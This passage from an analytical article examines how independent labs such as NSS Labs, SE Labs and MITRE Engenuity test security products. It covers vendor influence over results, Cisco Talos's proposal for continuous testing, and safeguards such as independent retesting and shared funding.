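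Scoring is a substantial change, because MITRE Engenuity used to tell vendors that its results would include no scores, rankings or ratings. Every vendor could then calculate its own score from the data and announce that it had won. Techzine describes the evaluations as a kind of open-book exam, because MITRE announced the threat in advance and vendors could adjust their tools during the test.

Stricter rules should make the results more useful to buyers, but they also give vendors more reason to stay away. Giving vendors a bigger say in the test's design may bring some of them back, though it risks making the test easier. MITRE will have trouble avoiding this trade-off as long as vendors can choose whether to take part.

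### What Cisco stands to gain

Cisco sells the kinds of product that a continuous programme would grade, and NSS Labs gave its firewall a "Caution" rating in 2025. The programme would retest a corrected version within days and replace the bad result. That would help Cisco, but it would equally help any other vendor that fixes its products.

The company also sells AI red teaming, which one of its executives promoted to its resellers, according to Narcisi. The service tests customers' AI applications, not firewalls, so Talos's proposal wouldn't directly create demand for it. But Cisco would benefit if buyers came to see adaptive AI testing as normal.

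Cisco has a less obvious advantage because it stress-tests its defences with AI models whose developers limit who can use them. If a testing lab attacked products with the same models, Cisco could rehearse for the test, but a small vendor without access could not. The lab could reduce this advantage by using several models and not naming them in advance.

None of this makes the proposal wrong. More frequent outside tests would give Cisco more chances to do badly in public, and a company that only wanted good publicity would be unlikely to ask for them. Liles has also seen these disputes from both sides. He told Ciminnisi that he tries to leave emotion out of talks with labs and stick to what went right, what went wrong and how to fix it.

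Cisco could make its case more convincing by entering a demanding public test. SE Labs plans to publish every vendor's results from the current round of PIVOT, but has named Cisco only as a participant in the private pilot.

### How much say should vendors have?

Vendors know their products best, and a lab that shuts them out will make avoidable mistakes. It may install a product wrongly or miss a setting that every trained administrator would use. Vendors also have to write the fixes, so customers of Palo Alto Networks and Fortinet would have waited longer for fixes in 2025 if the lab had not given the two companies the details of the successful attacks.

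But the same access lets a vendor improve its score without improving the product its customers use. A vendor that helps with the setup can choose settings that few customers could tolerate. If it sees its results early, it can write narrow rules for the attacks its product missed. If it can dispute every finding, it can delay publication until the results are out of date.

A lab can give vendors some of this access without the rest. It could let them check the installation but choose the settings itself, based on what customers run. It could send them the details of successful attacks, which they need to write a fix, but keep the score for the version it tested. If a vendor then corrects its product, the lab would publish a second score next to the first.

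### Which safeguards would work?

Testing products without the vendor's consent is the strongest protection against vendors who withdraw. The original NSS Labs held that any product good enough to sell was good enough to test. But its FAQ also shows that vendors can block the purchase or deactivate the product during the test. In a continuous programme, they have all year to find the lab's copies.

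When a vendor tried to avoid testing, NSS Labs often got the product from "interested parties", who could presumably include the vendor's rivals. A rival might well donate an old version or an unsuitable model. The lab should therefore buy its own copies, or at least publish where each one came from.

Large buyers could help by making consent to testing a condition of purchase. A government or a bank could contractually require vendors to sell to accredited labs and not switch off the labs' copies. This would cost buyers very little, and a vendor would find it harder to refuse an important customer than a lab.

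Publishing test methods is a weaker safeguard. In SE Labs' *Selling security*, chief executive Simon Edwards offered transparency as the answer to labs' dependence on vendors. But a lab can be open about an easy test, so someone who understands the method has to compare it with what attackers are doing.

PIVOT adds analysts from Gartner and Forrester as outside reviewers. They may notice a conclusion that the evidence doesn't support, but reading a lab's records is much easier than repeating its attacks, and the records don't include attacks the lab never tried. Both firms also have security vendors as clients.

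A better check would be to have a second lab repeat a small random sample of the attacks, plus any that a vendor disputes. Liles's repeatable evidence would be most valuable here. With complete logs from the first lab, the second could often settle a dispute in a day or two, whereas the dispute between CrowdStrike and NSS Labs took about two years to settle.

The rules for disputes would still need a deadline. For example, a vendor might have three working days to object to a result. If the second lab hadn't settled the matter by then, the first would publish the result with the objection attached. The lab should also keep a public list of every change it makes after a vendor has seen the results. Such a list would have explained why two versions of the 2025 firewall report contain different scores.

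Every vendor in a comparison should get early access to its results on the same day, and the lab shouldn't sell a faster service to vendors that pay for consultancy.

These rules would do little to reduce the lab's incentive to please paying customers. Its income would have to stay the same whether products did well or badly, so it could not rely on logo licences. Vendors and buyers could instead pay into a common fund for several years at a time, with vendors' fees based on their sales so that small companies could afford to take part. A separate board would hire the lab and choose which products to test. Buyers should hold most of the seats, because a board with a vendor majority could replace any lab whose tests its members disliked.
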